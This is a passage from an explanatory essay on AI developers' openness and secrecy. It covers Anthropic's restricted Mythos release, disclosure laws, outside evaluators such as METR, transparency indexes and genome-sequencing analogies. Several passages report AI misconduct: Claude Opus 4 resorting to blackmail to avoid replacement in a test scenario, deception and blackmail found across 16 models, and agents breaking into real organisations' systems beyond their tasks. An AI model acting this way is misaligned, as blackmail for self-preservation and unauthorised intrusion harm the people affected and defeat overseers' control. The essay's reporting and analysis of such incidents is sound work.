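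Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more when everybody has the same model, which probably differs between fields. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of computers. Nobody can protect people against a new biological virus that quickly. It may therefore be reasonable to publish a model that is good at finding software flaws but not one that is good at designing pathogens. Even in software, defenders need time, because many factories and hospitals run programs that nobody has updated for years.

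### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company offered the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, and said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that only the most skilled human security researchers were better at finding and exploiting such flaws.

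The danger seems to have been real. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. Many computers stay exposed for weeks after a flaw becomes public because their owners haven't installed the fix, so attackers with a tool this fast would have many targets.

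Observers also saw commercial reasons for the restriction. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Paulo Shakarian, a professor at Syracuse University, who thought Glasswing would appeal strongly to security chiefs at large companies. Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but suspected that the company also lacked the chips to serve such a large model to everyone. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about five times the price of its Opus model.

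Anthropic also promised them up to $100 million of free use, little more than a day's revenue at its then annual rate of $30 billion. The cost to Anthropic was lower because the $100 million is at list price.

The cost of the restriction depends on whether Anthropic had enough chips to serve more customers. If it did, it gave up weeks of sales of a model that beat its competitors' best, but if Whaling was right, it had little more to sell. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale nine weeks after the announcement, at twice the price of Opus. That release does not show whether safety or a shortage of chips had caused the delay, because the new safeguards were in place and models of this class had apparently become cheaper to run at about the same time.

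Safety explains Anthropic's openness about the dangers of Mythos Preview a little better than a shortage of chips does. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A company that was only short of chips could have kept quiet until it had more. But a long account of the model's power was also good advertising a few months before a share sale.

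### The July dispute over open models

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for customers, warned policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models. Thirty-five companies took the opposite position by signing a letter that Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared.

OpenAI and Anthropic stood to gain from tighter rules, because open models sell for much less than theirs. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who feared regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its largest companies.

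The signatories had as much at stake. Nvidia and Microsoft profit when free models spread. Krikorian also names Palantir, whose software works with models from several developers, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs many start-ups that save money by building on free models. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who posted their support, both ran companies that were trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

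OpenAI had published an open model of its own, gpt-oss, and did not oppose openness outright. Its spokesperson said that progress by Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework, but did not explain how the framework would treat such models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but the government had not yet written detailed standards for American models. Advocates of open models worried that a crackdown on distillation would hurt developers who had never copied anyone.

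Neither side's argument is wrong merely because it serves that side's interests. Amodei made his in 2023, well before cheap Chinese models threatened Anthropic's sales. Krikorian, whose employer Mozilla signed the letter, observes that the loudest safety arguments came when models were getting cheap. He attributes this timing to incentives and does not allege a conspiracy.

### Telling the motives apart

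Developers reveal more about their motives when safety and profit call for different decisions.

| Situation | A developer moved by safety would | A developer moved by profit would |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model that customers will pay a premium for | Keep the weights secret | Keep the weights secret |
| A dangerous model that is ready to sell | Wait, even at a loss | Sell access |
| A closed model after others have published equally capable ones | Have little reason to keep it closed | Keep it closed while it still sells |
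| A safety method that would also improve rivals' products | Publish it | Keep it secret |

The first row describes most frontier models, so closed weights alone can't settle the debate about motives. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-3 after BLOOM appeared belongs in the third row, and it fits the profit motive better than safety.

X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI delayed a model for a safety review and said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The month before, an agent it was testing had hacked Hugging Face. The delay gave competitors time to catch up, but a second break-in might have hurt OpenAI more, so a company that cared only about profit could have done the same. Waiting before anything has gone wrong is stronger evidence of a safety motive. Anthropic did this with the first Claude in 2022, and also with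 Mythos if it had enough chips to release it.

In October 2026, after Nathan Calvin questioned whether Anthropic still put safety first, Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made for safety. The list included strict safeguards on biology, the Mythos delay, the refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and support for regulation that was then unpopular. He acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, but he thinks other considerations compelled it to make several of them.

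Anthropic also relaxed some of its precautions before it sold shares, updating Fable and Mythos after customers complained about cost and refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that the new safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 per cent less often, and that some users would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. The complaints are evidence that the original safeguards had a commercial cost. If the new ones stop the same dangerous requests with fewer false alarms, Anthropic gave up no safety, but the percentages alone can't show that. OpenAI, which was also preparing to sell shares, said at the same time that only trusted testers would initially get the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model.

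A developer's support for laws that would bind it is another useful sign. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue developers that break the rules. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Anthropic's record is mixed, though, because its leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden significant parts of state law.

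Sharing safety research is a good test of a lab's motives only if the research helps competitors. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from human feedback, partly as safety work. The method later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. A lab that published something as useful today would give away a real advantage. Anthropic gave up much less when it released Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave, in October 2025. Anthropic also had a selfish reason to share the tool, since an accident at another company could bring stricter rules for everyone.

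### An open developer that removed hacking material

Anthropic can sell Fable to the public and keep Mythos for trusted customers, but an open developer has to give everybody the same weights, so it can only restrict an ability by weakening that ability for all users.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

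Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may be a more lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of small models. The models then resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and text about hacking is much easier to find than text about bioweapons.

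Leaving out the data gave Moonshot's customers, who include programmers who would like help with security, a weaker model. The loss was limited, because the previous version had scored only 33 per cent and the new one was still more than twice as good at hacking. Moonshot may also have hoped to discourage the American restrictions that officials had been discussing since July. Even so, a company that wanted only the best benchmark scores would have kept the data in.

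### Why companies hide bad news, and why they publish it

Bad test results may put off customers and give regulators a reason to act. If an incident leads to a lawsuit, the company's own report may help prove that it knew about a fault.

The company that tests its models most thoroughly can look the most dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario in which an engineer was about to replace it. Newspapers around the world wrote about Claude, while competitors that had not run such tests avoided this first round of headlines. Anthropic then tested 16 leading models from several companies and found deception and even blackmail in all of them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

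Companies also leave some useful safety research unpublished. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that DeepMind had become reluctant to publish papers that made Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals. Calvin French-Owen, who had just left OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that most of its safety work went unpublished and that the company should do more to publish it. Secrecy is not always the reason, since writing a paper takes time, many results are minor, and describing a new way around a model's safeguards could help criminals until somebody fixes the problem.

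Companies also have reasons to publish bad news. A bank about to give an AI agent access to its files wants to know how the agent might misbehave. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work somewhere that reports its failures. A company that discloses an incident itself can explain it before a journalist does, and regulators may be more willing to trust its other reports.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during three hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some, and that staff found a fourth break-in only after they began collecting transcripts to show METR. The company then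 scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

So outside scrutiny had an effect before METR published anything. Anthropic was less frank about what the break-ins meant. It told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled this better.

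The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a similar incident on 4 August. In nine of its 43 runs of one hacking test, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time. It therefore disclosed a weakness in its own methods as well as in Anthropic's model, and has since changed the practice.

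A public body shares some of a company's reasons to hide such an incident. Its managers may fear embarrassment, and a minister can dislike bad news as much as an investor does. Companies also voluntarily give the British institute early access to models, which could make it reluctant to upset them. But the institute has no sales or share price to protect, and a competitor cannot use its mistakes to win customers.

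Public laboratories' lack of customers also has a drawback. A company that reveals too little may lose a contract to one that reveals more, but a public laboratory that withholds bad results can face pressure only from parliament, auditors, journalists and its own staff, and they may not know what to ask for.

### Models that only the developer uses

Companies have a reason to keep their strongest models internal once those models can help build the next ones, because a rival that bought access could use them to speed up its own research.

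Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty clearly answered a narrower question, whether labs would sell models able to do AI research. Half of these 20 expected labs to keep the models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as the company and government policy.

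Competitive advantage came up in 12 of the interviews as a reason to keep these models internal, and a shortage of chips in 10. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a lab would lose money by selling that computing power to a customer for less than $1 million.

Ten researchers mentioned financial pressure as a reason for release. A start-up founder said people overestimate the chances of secrecy, because labs must keep showing investors growing revenue. The sample is not representative, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and some interviewees recommended others. The interviews still show that people close to the decision expect commercial reasons to matter, and mention security less often.

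Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers one such model, an internal system called Model 2 that the company judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders learned that the model existed and how Anthropic assessed its dangers, but they could not use it.

AI Frontiers argues that governments should require more information about internal models and the security around them. It notes that a thief who wants to reach the frontier has to steal the newest model, and that officials cannot judge the risk of a system they do not know about. It adds that some delay before public release can be useful, because companies can give defenders access to a new model first. Most of the proposed disclosure requires only confidential reports to a government, so it need not help competitors.

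### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

Since few outsiders can inspect a frontier model, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give selected evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons the company cannot publish everything. Some information could help malicious people, and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". The evaluators are supposed to see both kinds and tell the public what they conclude.

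In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that models posed very little risk by automating research. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of a different risk, harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from very low to low.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

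People who had read an internal version of an Anthropic report found examples in it that the company had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to omit them, since a list of gaps in its monitoring could help somebody exploit those gaps. But anyone who relied on the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

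*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a second difference between the two versions, over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

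METR later investigated this in person, spending the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewing about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

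| METR's work in autumn 2026 | Access | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk | Internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Study of research speed | Eleven weeks inside the company | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR published its full reasoning when it had seen relatively little evidence, but had to leave out much of the evidence when it had seen a great deal. This tradeoff is probably unavoidable while companies treat their research data as trade secrets, and it means the public has to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

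Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions, although it could have vetoed those of the October review. It can still demand narrow redactions, and METR may disclose when redactions affect its findings. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

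OpenAI announced comparable agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay can give the company time to fix a fault, but it could also postpone bad news until after a product launch.

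Critics doubt that these arrangements can restrain a company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not such a check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a company. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

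METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, although it accepts free use of the models, and it has published several unwelcome findings. Its record is better than Gyges' argument implies. Its lack of legal power is the more serious problem, because it would matter most when a company had something damaging to hide. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face adds in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an analysis of redacted data.

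A different proposal would let many more people take part. In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues want each frontier lab to publish a small model trained on the same data as its large one and then distilled from it. The small model would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many weights. They estimate that an eight-billion-weight version would cost about $93,000. They also cite experiments in which a method that disabled a hidden fault in one small model worked in others.

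The models in those experiments had at most a few billion weights, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model. A small model would also be too weak to attempt a break-in like the ones Claude carried out. Researchers could use a small model to study how training shapes behaviour, but they would still need access to a frontier model to find out what it can do.

### What the law makes developers disclose

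California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring some disclosure from frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the main duties under both state laws.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the public | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Safety framework | Summary of training data |
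| To officials | Critical incidents within 15 days | Critical incidents within 72 hours | Technical documentation on request, and serious incidents with the riskiest models |

California and Illinois place their fullest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must explain in their safety frameworks how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California also requires them to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public has no right to see those summaries. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

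None of these laws makes a company publish its weights or training recipe. SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets, and details that would endanger security, from the documents it publishes. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The European Union's AI Act gives officials information about a model's architecture and training but requires them to keep trade secrets confidential.

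SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be lawful under that rule, because the company's central estimate was below 2. Such a rule does little to stop developers from making true statements that omit the most useful information.

California's definition of a frontier model may also exclude some of the best models. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If the state counts operations the same way, the law did not require Anthropic to publish reports on those models, although the company normally publishes a system card anyway.

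Public developers face fewer of these duties. The EU's Act applies to public authorities and to models that developers give away, but it exempts models built solely for scientific research or for military and national security purposes. The developers of Apertus had to publish a summary of their data, but they avoided the stricter duties on testing and incidents because training even their larger model took fewer than 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes a systemic risk.

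The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 exempted accredited universities for their academic research. California's SB 53 applies to any "person" that trains a large enough model, and it is unclear whether that would include a state university. Neither state can regulate the federal government without its consent, so if the US Department of Energy trained a frontier model itself, it would not have to publish the safety framework that California requires from Anthropic.

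## What the evidence shows about ownership and openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the most detailed survey of what AI developers disclose, covers only companies. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published this latest edition in December 2025. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators include whether a company names its main data sources, reports the electricity it used for training, or explains how it enforces its rules for users.

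### Thirteen companies and a hundred indicators

The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven of them (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) wrote reports about their flagship models. For six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers compiled the reports themselves from public documents, with help from an AI agent. The remaining ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, did not reply or declined, with one saying its team was too busy.

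Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the process. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, although companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general.

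The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and changed the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying its model generated text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

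The set of companies changed too, and the four newcomers, xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek, averaged only 21.5 points. The nine companies scored in both years fell by about six points on average, roughly a third of the headline drop. Stanford CRFM reports that two of the nine, IBM and Writer, improved considerably.

Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a long technical report on Llama 2 but none on Llama 4.

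### Business customers and open weights

The final scores allow several comparisons between types of company:

| Type of company | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sells models mainly to businesses | 4 | 68 |
| Serves both businesses and consumers | 7 | 30 |
| Serves mainly consumers | 2 | 23 |
| Publishes its flagship's weights | 5 | 50 |
| Keeps its flagship's weights closed | 8 | 35 |
| Established technology company | 6 | 41 |
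| Start-up | 7 | 40 |

The largest gap in openness is between companies that sell to businesses and the rest. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of that model's legal and technical risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data and test results. Few people who use a chatbot at home would switch to another because its maker disclosed its data sources.

Open-weight developers also score higher on average than closed ones, but the gap depends on three of the business sellers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, which score far above everyone else. Two of the three publish their weights. Without these three companies, the remaining open-weight developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) and the seven remaining closed ones both average 30 points. Whether a company releases its weights is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will explain how it made them.

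The average scores of established companies and start-ups differ by less than one point. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, scored 46, above OpenAI and Google but below three ordinary companies. With only 13 companies, one unusual company can change any of these averages.

### Is openness a company's choice?

The researchers think a company's own choice explains more of the variation than industry conditions do. Every company faces the threat of copyright lawsuits and has competitors who want to know its methods. IBM nevertheless earned all 34 points for information about data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Current conditions evidently do not prevent a company from disclosing nearly everything Stanford's researchers asked about.

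That is good evidence against the excuse that no company in the industry could disclose more without seriously harming itself. But it doesn't show that incentives don't matter, because companies in the same industry can have very different ones. IBM sells software and consulting, and it told the researchers that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion weights had cost about $10 million to build. It had much less to lose by describing that model than OpenAI had by describing o3.

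Competitors with similar customers and similar secrets also tend to make similar choices, even though their managers decide separately. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators. If each company's points had fallen at random, they would have matched on about 51. Alibaba and DeepSeek matched on 88, against about 59 by chance.

Some companies also gave commercial reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that it kept it private to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google said that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its approach, and it also mentioned security.

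### The missing public institutions

The index cannot show whether public institutions are more open than companies, because the researchers left out nonprofit and academic developers. They explained that these developers' practices "naturally differ from profit-seeking companies". A comparison would need to test that claim, though it may well be true.

The first edition, in 2023, came closer because it included BLOOMZ, a version of the publicly supported BLOOM model, which the researchers assessed under Hugging Face's name. BLOOMZ scored 53, one point less than Meta's Llama 2, even though its data and code were published. About a third of the indicators concerned distribution and use, and a research project that gives away a model and then disbands has few usage statistics to publish and no customer service to describe.

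Other indexes do cover public and nonprofit developers. Academics at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index, which assesses each part of a model separately. The table compares its findings on four models. Two come from companies, and OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the American nonprofit. The Apertus column also draws on the technical report by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, published after the index assessed the model.

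| | Apertus 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Swiss public institutions | Ai2 | Meta | OpenAI |
| Weights | Open, with earlier versions | Open | Open to users who accept Meta's terms and give personal details | Open |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 |
| Pretraining data | Published | Published | General description | No information |
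| Fine-tuning data | Published | Published | Not disclosed | No information |
| Training code | Published | Published | Only code for running the model | No information |
| Description of methods | Technical report | Technical report | Model card | Model card |

According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry, Meta described the pretraining data as a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public Instagram posts. OpenAI disclosed even less about the data for gpt-oss, though its licence is more permissive than Meta's. The models that the two companies chose to give away are also not their strongest.

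On the openness leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's o3 has one point out of 18, while Apertus and OLMo share first place with 16. Nvidia is next, with 15 for a Nemotron model. That model gets full marks for its weights, methods and code, but scores lower than Apertus because Nvidia shares much but not all of its training data. Nvidia has become more open since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the index, when an earlier Nemotron model had 12 points.

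The European Open Source AI Index lists 123 models, apparently from the most open to the least. Public and nonprofit developers do well at the top, where YuLan, from a Chinese public university, is followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. But other public developers' models are much further down. Salamandra, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, is more than a quarter of the way down the list, and the Shanghai laboratory's Intern-S1 and Abu Dhabi's Falcon are in the lower half. Hugging Face and the chip maker AMD, both companies, have models among the first eleven.

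IBM's Granite is also in the lower half of the European index, although Stanford's researchers gave an earlier Granite model 95. Stanford's researchers mostly reward answering questions about data, which IBM does, while the European index measures whether the data themselves are available. It also gives credit for academic papers and standard dataset documentation. Universities produce these routinely, so the method may favour them a little.

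The last model on the list is Lumo, the assistant from the privacy company Proton. Proton's main shareholder is a nonprofit foundation.

### What OLMo implies about public control

A developer can be fully open without public control. No government controls Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014, but it publishes about as much as the Swiss public institutions do. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes releasing the "entire model flow", meaning each stage of development, so that users can trace the model back to its training data.

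Having no shareholders does not always make a developer more open. Ai2 has none who would lose money if a competitor used its recipe, which may help explain its openness. But the Abu Dhabi institute behind Falcon and the Dutch team behind GPT-NL also have no shareholders, and both keep a great deal to themselves. OpenAI was still a plain nonprofit when it first withheld the full GPT-2. Nvidia, one of the most profitable companies in the world, is almost as open as Ai2.

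Ai2, the Swiss institutions and Nvidia can all fund their work without selling access to a model. This explains the ranking better than public control or the absence of profit. The developers of GPT-NL have no shareholders and little hope of profit, but they have promised publishers a share of licence revenue, which they would lose if they made the model free to download.

A developer also needs a reason to publish. Ai2 has made openness part of its purpose. OpenAI's founders chose the broader purpose of benefiting humanity and believed from early on that this might require secrecy.

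Ai2 depends on outside funding, some of it from companies. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million to build open models for science. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reported that Google was giving Ai2 about $5 million and another $1.8 million in cloud credits to develop NeuralGCM, one of Google's weather models. Ai2 plans to add the ocean to the model and release the code for training it. Google evidently does not expect to earn much from selling long-range climate projections, so it does not demand secrecy in return for the money. It would be less likely to pay Ai2 to publish how Gemini is trained.

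Ai2 was still publishing its work openly at the end of November 2026, when it began a week of releases covering model training, research agents and AI that works with images. It has not had to decide whether to give away one of the world's strongest models.

### The race to sequence the human genome

Companies and public institutions have built very different AI models, which complicates comparisons between them. Genetics offers a closer match. Around 2000, a public project and a company both sequenced the human genome, the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA, and chose different rules for sharing the results.

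The Human Genome Project, funded mainly by the US government, began in 1990. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, its leaders agreed that laboratories should put new stretches of sequence in a public database within 24 hours. Under this agreement, known as the Bermuda Principles, laboratories gave up the chance to study their data privately first. The leaders wanted to help laboratories coordinate their work and to prevent any one laboratory from controlling part of the genome. Early publication also made the raw sequence harder to patent.

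Part of the Human Genome Project was privately funded. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for the Sanger Centre, which sequenced about a third of the genome. The centre's director, John Sulston, was among the strongest supporters of the Bermuda Principles. As with Ai2, a private nonprofit was at least as committed to openness as the government bodies.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of laboratory equipment announced a new company, soon called Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years. Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database. It could use everything the public laboratories released, but they could not use its data as freely. The public project responded by moving its deadline from 2005 to 2003.

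Both sides published drafts of the genome in February 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's sequence for free, and academics could use it for research and publish what they found. But users could not pass the data on, and companies needed a paid licence for commercial work. The journal *Science* let Celera publish its paper without placing the data in the usual public database, and many geneticists protested.

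Celera's restrictions on any given gene lasted two years at most. The public laboratories kept working, and each gene became free for everyone once they had sequenced it. They had sequenced all of them by April 2003. In 2005, Celera stopped selling its genome data and gave the data to the public database.

Comparing Celera with the public Human Genome Project is as close to an experiment on ownership and openness as history is likely to provide. Both worked on the same genome at the same time, with similar machines and often in the same country. Neither had a clear lead in ability that could explain their different rules on access to data. Celera restricted access because it had to earn money from the data. However, this is only one company and one public project, and other leaders might have chosen differently.

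### What Celera's restrictions cost

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams estimated how much Celera's restrictions had held back other people's work, using data on nearly 28,000 genes. As of 2001, Celera had sequenced 1,682 of them (about 6 per cent) that the public project had not yet sequenced. For each gene, Williams counted the scientific papers that linked it to a human trait or disease, and checked whether a diagnostic test based on it was on sale.

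By 2009 researchers had published an average of about 1.2 such papers on each of Celera's genes and 2.1 on each of the others. About 3 per cent of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5 per cent of the rest.

Those gaps probably exaggerate the harm. Public laboratories had sequenced some of the most medically interesting genes first, so the ones left to Celera may have been less promising. Williams addressed this in several ways. In one test, she compared Celera's genes with genes that the public project had sequenced in the same year, accounting for how much scientists had already written about each gene. In another, she checked whether research on the same genes increased once public laboratories had sequenced them and the restrictions had ended, since a gene's basic medical interest would not suddenly change on that date.

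Across these methods, she estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by around 20 to 30 per cent. The gap was still visible in 2009, six years after the last restriction ended. Scientists tend to build on earlier findings, and later researchers had fewer of them for genes that few people had studied in 2001.

Williams could not rule out every difference between the two groups, because interest in a gene can change over time for reasons that no database records. If scientists who avoided Celera's genes studied other genes instead, the loss to science as a whole was less than 20 to 30 per cent.

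A bigger objection is that without Celera, sequencing the whole genome might have taken longer, since the public project sped up after Celera appeared. If competition brought forward the sequencing of thousands of genes by a year or two, Celera could have done more good than harm despite its restrictions. Williams's study does not settle this question because it compared Celera's genes with what would have happened if they had been free from the start, not with a history in which Celera never existed.

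The harm also seems to depend on the kind of restriction. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on human genes had, on average, no measurable effect on later research or products. They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and also used differences in how strict patent examiners were. Patent applicants have to describe their inventions publicly, and many academics ignore patents. Celera, by contrast, controlled the data through agreements with its users, much as AI companies rely on secrecy and terms of service. Its history is therefore probably a better guide to AI than the history of gene patents.

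Celera is only a loose comparison for AI labs. It let academics see the whole genome sequence, which is more access than most frontier labs give them to a model. The public project also ended Celera's control within two years by producing the same data. No public institution is about to end Anthropic's or OpenAI's control over their models in this way, though competing companies might.

### Research mice

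A study of laboratory mice shows more clearly who gains when access becomes easier. In the 1980s, Harvard researchers engineered a cancer-prone mouse, known as the OncoMouse. Harvard patented it, and DuPont, a chemical company that had helped fund the work, got an exclusive licence. DuPont also controlled Cre-lox, a method for switching particular genes on or off. The company asked for a share in discoveries that scientists made with these tools and limited how they could pass mice on to colleagues.

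In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that largely removed these obstacles for academics. In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues used this change to measure the effect of openness. They tracked papers that cited the original research on the affected mice, before and after the agreements, and compared the trend with that for mice made by other methods, which the agreements did not cover.

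Research using the affected mice increased, and much of the increase came from scientists and institutions that had not worked with them before. These newcomers also took the research in a wider range of directions. Murray and colleagues found no decline in the creation of new engineered mice, even though scientists could charge less for them.

These results suggest that an AI company may not know what it is preventing when it withholds a model. It can ask its existing partners what they would do with the weights, but in the mouse study a large part of the gain came from newcomers. However, citations capture academic work much better than commercial products, and DuPont's concessions were for academics.

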